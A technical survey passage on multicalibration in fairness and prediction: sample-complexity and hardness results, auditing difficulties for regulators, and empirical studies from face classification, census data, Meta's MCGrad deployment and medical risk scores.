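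Calibration without groups takes data from about 1/ε² people, because the bank can give everyone the overall repayment rate and only has to estimate that one rate to within ε. Multicalibration needs at least this many people, and for years the known methods needed far more. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the guarantee for the 2017 algorithm is about 1/ε⁷ when converted to the summed error. Several later algorithms, including one by Haghtalab and colleagues, reduced this to 1/ε⁴, but their predictors choose scores partly at random.

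In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proved that about 1/ε³ examples are enough for multicalibration, and that some group classes need that many even if the predictor's scores are random.

| Tolerance ε | Calibration without groups (1/ε²) | Multicalibration, best possible (1/ε³) | Multicalibration, 2017 algorithm (1/ε⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 | 1.28 billion |

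These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so a bank should not use them as target sample sizes. They do show how fast the requirements grow, since halving the tolerance multiplies the three figures by 4, 8 and 128. The last column is what the proof for the 2017 algorithm requires, and the algorithm itself may often need less.

The method that reaches 1/ε³ processes the examples one at a time. It chooses a rule for scoring people before each example, then adjusts the rule in response to the errors so far. The final predictor picks one of these rules at random for each applicant. Okoroafor describes a later algorithm by Noarov and Roth that gives each applicant a fixed score and needs about the same amount of data.

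### Why 1/ε² is not enough

The proof that some classes need 1/ε³ examples constructs a population for which a rough predictor is not good enough. The population has about 1/ε equally common types of applicant, whose repayment rates rise in equal steps. With ten types, the rates might be close to 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Each rate is then shifted slightly up or down, by an amount proportional to ε, and the bank does not know in which direction.

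Without groups, the bank could ignore the staircase and give everyone 0.5, but the groups prevent this. For any score v, the types whose repayment rate is below v are exactly those before some point on the staircase. A group of everyone before that point would contain all the overestimates at the score v and none of the underestimates, so the errors in that group could not cancel.

The proof uses a collection of groups whose weighted sums come close to every such point, and this collection is much smaller than one with a separate group for each point. If the predictor has a small summed error on each of these groups, its scores must be close to the true repayment rates for most types. One can then tell from the scores which rates are shifted up and which down.

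To get that information, the bank needs data on about 1/ε³ people. Detecting a shift of about ε in one type's repayment rate takes about 1/ε² people of that type, and there are about 1/ε types.

The extra examples are unnecessary if the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks. Three groups divide people into at most eight cells, according to which groups they belong to, and the bank can give each cell its own observed repayment rate. This takes about 8/ε² examples. But each added group can double the number of cells. With ten groups there can be 1,024 cells, and at ε = 0.1 this simple method would need about 100,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for the better method.

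Multicalibration becomes even more demanding when predicting more than one quantity. A hospital, for example, may want to know both how long a patient is likely to stay and how uncertain that is. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be impossible to multicalibrate a prediction of variance by itself. Suppose half of all patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. The variance within each half is zero, so a predictor that is right about each half must predict zero for everyone. But the variance across all patients, who share that prediction, is 1/4. Predicting the average stay as well solves the problem, because it separates the two kinds of patient.

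Lu and colleagues prove that k linked quantities of this kind, with k at least 2, require about 1/ε^(k+2) examples. At ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 examples for two quantities and 100,000 for three. The proof again uses hidden shifts, but the types now form a grid of about 1/ε^k cells instead of a single staircase, and each cell still requires about 1/ε² people.

### Many groups are cheap, but small groups are expensive

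The number of groups in C hardly affects the amount of data. In the bound that Okoroafor cites from Noarov and Roth, it appears only in the second term of

1/ε³ + (ln |C|)/ε²,

where |C| is the number of groups and ln is the natural logarithm. At ε = 0.1, this gives about 2,100 examples for the 77,520 conjunctions of four attributes from the first section. For the 194 billion decision trees it gives about 3,600. The class is 2.5 million times larger, but the bank needs less than twice as much data.

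The risk of a misleading sample falls exponentially as the sample grows. Suppose the bank wants to estimate an average to within 0.1. By a standard bound, each additional 115 people cut the risk of a larger error to one-tenth. If the bank has ten times as many groups to check, it needs one-tenth of the risk for each to keep the overall risk the same, which takes 115 more people.

Small groups require larger samples, because they contribute few people and multicalibration divides those people by score. With ten score intervals, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about one person per interval in a sample of 1,000.

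The bounds from 2017, which limit the error inside each group, show the effect of the group share γ:

| Condition | Examples needed, up to constants and smaller logarithms | Increase if γ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | ln \|C\| / (α²γ) | 10 times |
| Multicalibration | ln \|C\| / (α^5.5 γ^1.5) | 32 times |

Multiaccuracy is much cheaper than multicalibration, since it does not divide the groups by score and its groups never change during the corrections.

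If the bank uses the summed error, it has to make ε smaller in proportion to the group's share of the population, as the second section explained. For an error of at most 0.1 within the group, 1/ε³ is a million if the group makes up a tenth of the population and a billion if it makes up a hundredth. A bank concerned with only a few small groups would do better to collect more data about them.

### Why the search can be infeasible

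Even with enough data, a computer may be unable to find the groups whose scores are wrong. The 2017 algorithm has to check the groups one by one unless a fast weak agnostic learner (the kind of search method described in the third section) is available for the class.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that anyone who can quickly learn a multicalibrated predictor for C can also use it as a weak agnostic learner for C. The need for a weak agnostic learner is therefore unavoidable, and the two tasks are about equally hard.

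The conversion starts with yes/no labels, half of each, that we want to predict better than chance. We treat the labels as outcomes and learn a predictor that is multicalibrated on C and on the whole population. Then we round its scores, predicting "yes" for everyone above 1/2 and "no" for everyone else. Suppose C contains a group with half of the people, 60% of whom have the label "yes". The scores must then average 0.6 in that group and 0.4 outside it, so they are at least 0.1 away from 1/2 on average. Because the scores are also calibrated, the rounded predictions are right at least 60% of the time, and we don't need to know in advance which group to look at.

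Agnostic learning is known to be hard, and the equivalence means that multicalibration is hard too. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are classes C of groups for which every multicalibration algorithm needs time of at least |C|^t, for some constant t > 0. The time grows as a power of the number of groups, while the amount of data needed grows only with its logarithm.

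Cryptography provides functions that show how large the gap can be. Such a function combines a secret key with a person's file and outputs yes or no. To anyone without the key, the outputs look like coin tosses. Let C contain one group for each 128-bit key, made up of the applicants for whom the function outputs yes with that key. Suppose that applicants in one of these groups repay 90% of the time and all others 10% of the time. There are 2^128 groups, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 89, so the formula above gives about 10,000 examples at ε = 0.1. These examples contain enough information to identify the group, but an algorithm that could find the pattern quickly would break the cryptography.

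Real lending data are unlikely to contain a group hidden in this way. The result rules out a method that is fast for every class and population, but a method could still work well on the data a bank has.

### The price of using an optimisation routine

Okoroafor considers a bank that does have a good search routine for its class C. The routine takes a list of people, each with a positive or negative weight, and returns the group in C with the largest total weight. Researchers call it an oracle for empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The learner can use the routine any reasonable number of times but has no other access to the class.

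The amount of data then depends on the VC dimension of C, written d, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of people whom the groups in C can divide in every possible way. If every group has the form "income above some cut-off", d is 1, because a group can include or exclude any one person, but no group can include the poorer of two people and exclude the richer. A finite class has a VC dimension of at most log₂ |C|, which is 16 for the conjunctions of four attributes and 37 for the decision trees. An infinite class can also have a small VC dimension, such as 19 for the linear threshold rules on 18 features that Kearns and colleagues used.

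In October 2026, Okoroafor gave an algorithm that learns a multicalibrated predictor through such a routine from about d/ε³ examples. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ examples or more. Okoroafor's algorithm calls the routine about d/ε⁶ times. With d = 37 and ε = 0.1, that is 37,000 examples and 37 million calls, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

A learner that can go through the whole class needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples, or 4,700 in this case. The bank therefore needs about eight times as much data to use the faster search. Okoroafor also proves that, in general, no other way of using the routine can avoid the need for extra data when d is at least about 1/ε and not vastly larger.

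In the proof, a few revealing groups are hidden among an enormous number of random ones. If the routine ever returned a revealing group, the bank would learn everything it needs. But whatever weights the bank submits, some random group fits them at least as well, so the routine can correctly return that one instead. The bank therefore has to discover about d/ε hidden shifts in repayment rates from the data alone, and each takes about 1/ε² examples. The bound may not apply to a bank that knows how its groups are built and can use this in its search.

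### Checking somebody else's model

Unlike the bank, a regulator receives a finished model and wants to estimate its multicalibration error. Okoroafor proves that for some classes this is harder than learning a good predictor. Estimating the error can be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm, even when the optimisation routine is very fast and learning is therefore feasible.

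The difficulty comes from errors in opposite directions. Suppose one group's scores are too high at 0.2 and too low at 0.8. Multicalibration counts both errors in full. But if the regulator submits the raw errors as weights, the two cancel in the routine's total, and the routine may overlook the group. The regulator could reverse the sign of all errors at the score 0.8 before the search, but it doesn't know in advance which scores' errors to reverse. With m different scores, there are 2^m combinations of signs to try.

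This takes 1,024 searches for a model with ten scores, which may be practical, but about 10³⁰ for a model with 100 scores. Okoroafor shows that no method can avoid this kind of difficulty for all classes unless problems that almost everyone believes to be hard have fast solutions. Even estimating the error to within a certain fixed percentage can be infeasible. A faster method needs fewer than 400 searches for 100 scores, but its answer may be wrong by a factor of ten.

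The bank avoids the difficulty by building its own predictor in a way that provably keeps the error small, so it never has to measure the error of an arbitrary model. A regulator who trusts the bank's procedure can rely on the same proof, but one who receives only the model cannot. The error-rate conditions of Kearns and colleagues do not have this disadvantage. They involve a single yes/no decision for each person, so a regulator with a good optimisation routine can check them directly.

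The regulator could instead test for the swap error, which is measured using the worst group at each score separately. This takes only two searches per score, one for overestimates and one for underestimates, or 200 for a model with 100 scores. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary multicalibration error, so any model that passes this test also passes the ordinary one. But the regulator might reject a model that meets the ordinary standard. In the second section's example with ten groups, the ordinary error was 0.01 and the swap error was 0.1.

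The stricter test also needs more data. For a model with 100 scores, a class with d = 37 and a precision of 0.1, the formulas give about 14,000 examples for the ordinary error and 370,000 for the swap error. To meet the stricter standard with Okoroafor's algorithms, the bank would need 370,000 examples at ε = 0.1 instead of 37,000.

A regulator could instead require banks to base their decisions on about ten score levels. This would make the search for the ordinary error feasible, but the scores would distinguish less finely between applicants.

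All these methods assume a routine that always finds the best group in C. Ordinary learning methods don't guarantee this, so a regulator using one can show that a model fails but not that it passes. To show that it fails, the regulator finds a group with clearly wrong scores and confirms the error on new data.

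## What has happened when these methods were tried on real data?

Correcting a model for many groups has helped most when the original model performed badly on some of them and there was plenty of data. It has often made little difference on smaller datasets when the model was already well calibrated.

### Gender classification from face images

In 2018, the Gender Shades project tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. According to Kim and colleagues, all three were about 90% accurate on a popular benchmark, but their accuracy differed by up to 34 percentage points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

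Kim and colleagues recreated this situation the same year to test Multiaccuracy Boost, the correction method described in the third section. They trained a neural network on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs, and it classified 98.4% of its test images correctly. They then applied the network to two other collections. The auditor was a ridge regression on a compressed description of each image, and it received no information about race or skin colour.

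The first collection, LFW+a, has a similar demographic make-up to CelebA. The method stopped after seven rounds, with these error rates on 6,880 test images:

| Group | Original model | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Black men | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

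The last column shows a rival approach, which retrains the last two layers of the network on the same audit images. Unlike Multiaccuracy Boost, it requires access to the model's internals. The two methods did about equally well for women, and Multiaccuracy Boost did better for black women. Both made more mistakes on men than the original model did, though their error rates were still much lower for men than for women.

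The second collection, PPB, comes from the Gender Shades project. It is balanced by gender and skin colour but small, with 855 images for the auditor and 415 for testing. Multiaccuracy Boost reduced the error rate for darker-skinned women from 39.8% to 12.5%, and the overall rate from 9.9% to 3.9%. Retraining did better here, with rates of 6.8% and 2.2%. Among 88 darker-skinned women, the original model made about 35 mistakes, compared with 11 after Multiaccuracy Boost and 6 after retraining. Both methods clearly improved on the original model, but they differed from each other by only about five mistakes. When Kim and colleagues reduced the number of audit images, Multiaccuracy Boost did better than retraining.

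### Income and disease

Kim and colleagues also predicted which people in the Adult census dataset earn more than $50,000. They removed race and gender from the data and trained a neural network on 27,145 people. An auditor using data from 3,017 more people then reduced the error rate on a separate test set from 19.3% to 14.7%. The error rate for white men, which had been the highest, fell the most, from 24.9% to 18.3%. The rate for black women was already low and fell only from 4.8% to 4.5%.

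For comparison, a separate network trained for each of the four groups defined by race and gender gave an overall error rate of 19.7%. This test favored Multiaccuracy Boost, because only 3,017 audit records were split among the four networks, while Multiaccuracy Boost started from a model trained on nine times as many.

A third test used the records of 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and an invented disease whose relation to the recorded features varied with age and sex. The original model was least accurate for older women, the smallest group. Multiaccuracy Boost lowered their error rate from 36.8% to 26.5% without using age or sex.

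The auditor improved overall accuracy in all these tests. Kim and colleagues accept that poor initial training may explain part of the gain, but they doubt that it explains all of it. In the income and disease tests, they did not check whether adding the audit data to the original training data would work as well.

### How to measure the error in the worst group

Later studies mostly test calibration within groups, which is harder to measure than an error rate. Most use a fixed list of easily described groups, compute a calibration error for each group, and report the largest. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses such a list and calls the use of one common.

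The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts a group's members into score intervals, usually ten, and averages the gaps between score and outcome:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |average score in interval b − share with outcome 1 in interval b|,

where n is the size of the group and n_b the number of members in interval b.

Chance alone makes this number positive. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads a group's scores evenly from 0 to 1, the ECE averages about 1/√n for a group of n people, which is 0.1 for 100 people, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. Picking the largest of 20 such numbers exaggerates the error further. A worst-group error of 0.1 can therefore mean either that the model misjudges the group or merely that the group is small.

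The boundaries between intervals also matter, because scores of 0.299 and 0.301 fall into different intervals. A newer measure, smooth ECE, avoids fixed boundaries by averaging over nearby scores.

Tax and colleagues use a third measure for MCGrad, the boosted-tree method from the third section. They line up a group's members by score and look for the range of scores where the outcomes differ most from the predictions in total:

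ECCE = (1/n) · max over score ranges of |Σ (y − f(x))|.

The multicalibration error, or MCE, is the largest value of ECCE/σ in any group, where σ = (1/n)·√(Σ f(x)(1 − f(x))) estimates how far chance would typically move the group's average outcome. For a perfectly calibrated model, ECCE/σ averages about 1.6 in a single large group.

Suppose 400 people each have a score of 0.5, and 230 of them repay instead of the expected 200. The ECCE is 30/400 = 0.075 and σ is 0.025, so the ratio is 3. With 40,000 people and the same repayment rate, the ECCE is still 0.075 but the ratio is 30. The MCE measures the strength of the evidence for an error, which depends on both the amount of data and the size of the error.

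In tests by Tax and colleagues, an uncorrected model had an MCE of 4.0 on a medical dataset with 11,079 people and 87.3 on a census dataset with 3.2 million. But on an absolute scale, the two errors were almost the same, at 0.0265 and 0.0274.

### Many ordinary models need no correction

In the broadest test of multicalibration so far, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on ten types of model and nine datasets. Five of the datasets were tables of personal or financial records, two were text and two were images.

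For each dataset, they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups using features that some people might consider sensitive, such as "black women" in the census data and "married, age over 60" in the credit data. Each group had to contain more than 0.5% of the dataset. They kept a fixed test set and repeatedly split the remaining data between training and validation, five times for tabular data and three times for text and images. For tabular data, they also varied the share of training data reserved for the corrections from 5% to 100%.

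They compared the uncorrected models with two multicalibration methods, the 2017 algorithm and the game-based family by Haghtalab and colleagues. They also tried ordinary recalibration methods, which ignore groups. These included Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts old scores into new ones, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.

On MEPS, a survey of medical expenditure, the largest smooth ECE in any group was as follows:

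| Model | Uncorrected | 2017 algorithm | Game-based algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

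The first three models were already fairly well calibrated, and no method improved them by more than chance could explain. The last three often produce scores that are poor probabilities, and the corrections helped them. Isotonic regression, which doesn't use group information, achieved most of the improvement for naive Bayes but did not help the other two.

The 2017 algorithm has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, in every row. This is probably because its best setting reserved all the training data for corrections, so the original model no longer mattered. The uncorrected neural network was 86.4% accurate.

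The results on most of the other tables were similar. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by at most 0.01 on the census, credit and bank marketing data, but by 0.03 to 0.07 on HMDA, a dataset of US mortgage applications. On HMDA, choosing the amount of reserved data that gave a neural network its lowest group error lowered the network's accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Hansen and colleagues repeated the tests on tables with a different list of groups and reached largely the same conclusions.

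Corrections were more useful for text and images, where there was more data. The 2017 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests:

- For a model that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.
- For a model that rates product reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, while accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 84.8%. Isotonic regression reduced the error only to 0.078.
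- For a model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043. Isotonic regression did better, at 0.032.

Theory was a poor predictor of the algorithms' relative performance. The game-based algorithms need much less data in theory, but on tabular data they beat the 2017 algorithm in only 7 of the 24 cases with a clear difference. On text and images, the 2017 algorithm matched or beat them every time. However, the game-based algorithms were less sensitive to their settings on tabular data.

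Finding good settings is slow. Trying all of them for one model on 100,000 examples took one to two hours, and many settings gave no improvement. Reusing the training data for the corrections, instead of reserving some, sometimes worked but raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models on the credit data. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying ordinary recalibration first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. This is sensible because recalibration by isotonic regression is fast and has no settings to choose.

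The choice of error measure could also change the conclusion. For the decision tree on MEPS, the game-based algorithms reduced the largest ordinary ECE from 0.261 to 0.156, but they reduced the largest smooth ECE only from 0.166 to 0.155, which was no more than the random variation between runs. In datasets with more than 100,000 examples, the two measures nearly always favoured the same model.

Hansen and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study by Detommaso and others, who used multicalibration to make language models' confidence scores more reliable overall and did not focus on protected groups. Detommaso's team had similar trouble with the standard algorithm and had to stop it early.

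### MCGrad on public datasets

Tax and colleagues report better results for MCGrad in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026. They used 11 public datasets, seven of them from the US census, and started from a logistic regression on each. They compared MCGrad with isotonic regression, the 2017 algorithm and DFMC, a recent method that also uses boosted trees but needs a list of groups.

They measured the MCE in two ways. The first used a very large collection of groups, generated by combining features. The second used the shorter lists from Hansen and colleagues. The average reductions were:

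| Method | Large collection of groups | Short lists |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| DFMC | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| 2017 algorithm | 1% | 36% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for the large collection of groups, but on only 5 for the short lists. Most of its advantage on the large collection arises because DFMC and the 2017 algorithm correct only the groups on their list, so they can hardly be expected to do well on thousands of others. Poor performance on unlisted groups is still a fair criticism of methods that need a list, because a bank may not know beforehand which groups its model will harm.

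MCGrad was also much faster than the other methods when there were many groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds to correct one score, compared with about 1,300 for DFMC and 5,000 for the 2017 algorithm. Running MCGrad for only one round instead of several more than doubled the MCE on six of the datasets.

MCGrad was the only method that improved predictions substantially, lowering the average log loss by about 10%. Part of this improvement probably has little to do with calibration, because MCGrad adds boosted trees, which can learn patterns that a logistic regression cannot express. On the national income data, for example, MCGrad raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank high earners above others, from 0.74 to 0.83. Isotonic regression left it at 0.74, as expected, because it never reverses the order of two people. The benchmarks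 do not include an ordinary boosted-tree model, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the repeated corrections.

### MCGrad at Meta

Results from Meta's own systems partly address this objection. Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 27 models that already used boosted trees and Platt scaling. In online A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model on live traffic, the MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of the 27, and Meta replaced the old versions of those models.

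On a second platform, the company evaluated models with and without MCGrad in two periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 120 | 65 |
| Log loss improved | 88.7% of models | 80.3% of models |
| Overall ECE improved | 86% of models | 86% of models |
| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in overall ECE | −54% | −58% |

Prediction therefore typically improved only a little, while overall calibration improved a lot. In the least successful tenth of models, the overall calibration error rose by at least 8% in the first period and 26% in the second. Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes by the engineers who set them up, such as using training and test data from different populations.

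The deployment of MCGrad is the largest known use of multicalibration. Together, the models that use it make more than a million predictions per second. But the company evaluated its own method on private data, so outsiders cannot check the results. The published figures for the deployed models cover overall log loss, ranking and calibration but not errors for individual groups, so they do not show that any group of users received fairer predictions.

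MCGrad spread because it usually improved predictions and returned the original model when its first round of corrections did not help. Fairness does not seem to have been the main reason for adopting it. Tax and colleagues report that Meta's engineers cared about multicalibration but refused to accept any loss of predictive performance for it, and wanted a method that worked without anyone adjusting its settings.

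### Do these results conflict?

Tax and colleagues say that their experience contradicts two of Hansen and colleagues' findings, namely that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. The detailed results from the MCGrad benchmarks suggest that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They include the largest smooth ECE on the short lists of groups, which is how Hansen and colleagues measured success:

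| Dataset | People | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | 2017 algorithm | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| HMDA mortgages | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Census, moving home | 616,207 | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| Census, public health insurance | 1,123,374 | 0.103 | 0.105 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
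| Census, employment | 3,207,990 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Census, health insurance | 3,207,990 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

On the two smallest datasets, MCGrad does no better than isotonic regression, as Hansen and colleagues found for other multicalibration methods. On the census data, both multicalibration methods reduce the error substantially, and isotonic regression usually does not. Hansen and colleagues also found that corrections work best with plenty of data, though their largest table had only about 200,000 people. With a large dataset, an algorithm can distinguish real errors in a group from chance, and some records can be set aside for corrections without weakening the original model.

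The original model also differs. Every row of the table starts from a logistic regression, which is too simple to fit some groups well. A neural network trained on millions of census records might leave much less to correct. None of these studies tested that combination, so it is unclear how much correction would improve a good neural network on large public datasets.

Meta's A/B tests compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, which can be a weak baseline. In one test on census data about laptop computers, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that Platt scaling raised the multicalibration error of a boosted-tree model from 0.05 to 0.41, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.03. If Platt scaling also did badly on some of Meta's models, part of MCGrad's advantage there would be easy to match.

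A bank with 20,000 customers and a well-calibrated model would probably gain little from multicalibration. A bank with several million customers has good reason to try it, particularly if its model is simple or it can't list the groups that matter.

### Medical risk scores

Doctors often use risk scores developed on other populations, so there is more miscalibration to correct. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) examined two such scores, one for cardiovascular disease and one for bone fractures, using the records of more than a million patients each. The study was part of work at Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation. Both scores were well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for many groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

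The researchers adapted the 2017 algorithm to correct the scores. They measured "calibration in the large", which compares a group's average predicted risk with how often its members fell ill. The corrections reduced the variance of this measure across the groups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for the fracture score. In an earlier version of the study, presented in a talk on SlidesLive (2019), they moved the 20th and 80th percentiles of the groups to 0.97 and 1.07 for the cardiovascular score, where 1 is ideal. The corrections did not make the scores worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

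These results are among the strongest for any of the methods, and they concern tools that doctors use. However, calibration in the large checks only the average in each group, so the results are evidence of multiaccuracy but not of multicalibration.

A correction might also stop working when the population changes. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*. In one, the new patients came from a different place and time, and in the other, they differed because of migration. The models were corrected for multiaccuracy on the original patients only. Among the new patients, the average error across groups was still 72% lower than without the correction, and its variance was 71% lower. Two experiments cannot cover every kind of change, though, and Tax and colleagues warn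 that MCGrad can make predictions worse after some changes in the population.

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested whether corrections need to cover intersections explicitly. They predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital, using 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 to a children's hospital in the same city. They applied multicalibration either to each attribute separately (race, ethnicity and gender) or to combinations of them. They repeated this 100 times, each time training on a random half of the visits and testing on the other half. The average ECE across the intersectional groups was:

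| Hospital | No correction | Single attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hospital | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Children's hospital | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Correcting for single attributes gave half of the available improvement at the first hospital and most of it at the second. The models' ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed. For Asian men at the general hospital, correcting for combinations of attributes instead of single attributes lowered the error from 0.091 to 0.062.

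The algorithm's tolerance was 0.01, far below the errors that remained on the test data. Some of the difference is probably due to small groups. American Indian and Alaska Native men made up 0.1% of visits to the general hospital, or about 80 visits in each test half. Their error was 0.119 with single attributes and 0.097 with combinations. By the rough rule of 1/√n, even a perfectly calibrated model could have a measured error of about 0.11 in a group that small. There are therefore too few visits to determine whether the corrected scores are right for these men.

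Ordinary recalibration is sometimes enough in medicine too. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) examined a tool in use at a group of New York hospitals. Fitting a logistic curve to the tool's scores improved calibration overall and for different groups of patients. The study did not test whether multicalibration would have done better.

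Researchers have also used multicalibration for a purpose unrelated to fairness. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) describe a risk score they built early in the pandemic, before they had enough records of infected patients. They first built a model to predict the risk of a severe respiratory infection, then used the multicalibration algorithm to match its average predictions to published COVID-19 death rates by age and sex. When they later checked the score against real patients, the 15% marked as high-risk included 88% of those who died, according to the abstract on Ben-Gurion University's *Publications by Author* page.

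### No measurements of fairness to individuals

In these experiments, the researchers compared error rates, average scores or calibration across groups, or reported results for everyone together. None of them measured fairness to individuals or tested whether similar people received similar scores.

Kim and colleagues give only the overall error rate for each group, but they could also have reported how many people the corrections harmed, at least where the right answer is known. In the LFW+a test, the error rate for men rose by 2.5 percentage points, so at least 2.5% of the men must have gone from a correct classification to a wrong one. The share is higher if the method also corrected some of the original mistakes about men. Some women may also have gone from a correct classification to a wrong one, even though their error rate halved.

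The UK Biobank experiment offered an even better opportunity to test fairness to individuals, because Kim and colleagues had invented the disease and knew exactly how each person's features determined the outcome. They could have checked whether people with nearly identical features and the same outcome received similar scores before and after the corrections, but they reported only average error rates by age and sex.

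## Who chooses the groups, and who is still left out?

A predictor that meets its multicalibration condition exactly can still fail people whom the features do not distinguish from others, who are too few to count as a group, or whose outcomes the bank recorded badly. Each of these failures depends on choices that somebody made before the algorithm ran.

### Groups that the features cannot express

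As earlier sections noted, an auditor cannot find a group that the recorded features do not distinguish. Kim and colleagues tested how much the auditor's view of the data matters in their experiment on face photographs. The auditor worked with a list of numbers summarising each photograph, and they compared three such summaries. One came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images so that it can rebuild them. The other two came from the last and second-to-last layers of the gender classifier that they were trying to correct. On PPB, the small collection balanced by gender and skin colour, the error rates after correction were:

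| What the auditor saw | Everyone | Women | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder summary | 3.9% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Classifier's last layer | 4.3% | 7.6% | 13.6% |
| Classifier's second-to-last layer | 5.1% | 9.7% | 17.0% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder preserves information such as skin colour, while a network trained only to recognise gender may lose some of it. But the counts are small. The test set has 88 darker-skinned women, so the three rates correspond to 11, 12 and 15 mistakes. On the larger LFW+a collection, the classifier's own layers led to about 13 mistakes on black women instead of 12. All three summaries brought the error for darker-skinned women on PPB far below the original 39.8%, so an auditor can work with imperfect features if they contain some information about the group.

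The obvious remedy is to give the auditor more features, including protected ones. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* gives a medical example in which the underreporting of family history differed by race. A model that ignored race underpredicted the risk of black participants. Including race improved calibration, and among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Earlier critics had feared that adjusting for race would instead move black patients into lower risk categories and cause them to miss screening. A hospital therefore has to check how the adjustment affects predictions in its own model, which it can do only if it has recorded race.

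### Groups below the size limit

People who are in the minority in several ways at once belong to small groups. Suppose three independent attributes each have a minority value that 10% of applicants hold. Then 72.9% of applicants have all three majority values, and only 0.1% have all three minority values, which is 100 people out of 100,000. If the minimum group share γ is 1%, the bank makes no guarantee for these 100 people as a group. The guarantees for the larger groups they belong to may not help them, as in fairness gerrymandering.

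Kim and colleagues point out that the audit data do not have to match the population. A bank can deliberately include more people from groups that have suffered discrimination. Under the undivided form of multiaccuracy with a tolerance of 0.005, a group with a 1% share may have an average error of 0.5. If the bank raises the group's share of the audit data to 10%, that limit falls to 0.05, while the limits for groups outside it rise by only a tenth. This works well for a group that the bank can name and recruit. Copying the group's few existing records would not help, because the copies would repeat the same chance patterns.

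Gohar and Cheng describe another option, differential fairness, which sets no minimum group size. It builds on a US legal test that treats an outcome as biased if a disadvantaged group's success rate is below 80% of an advantaged group's. Under differential fairness, the ratio of success rates between any two groups defined by combinations of protected attributes, however rare, must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. With ε = 0.22, that range is roughly 0.8 to 1.25.

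The rates are then hard to estimate. If a bank has refused all five applicants with some combination of attributes, their observed success rate is zero and the ratio violates any limit. Adding imaginary applicants, say one approved and one refused, smooths the estimate to 1 in 7. But this rate is above zero only because of the imaginary approval, and adding a different mix of applicants would have changed the verdict.

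### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

All of these methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same conduct, a predictor of arrests that is calibrated in every group will give that neighbourhood's residents higher scores, and the auditor will not detect the difference in policing.

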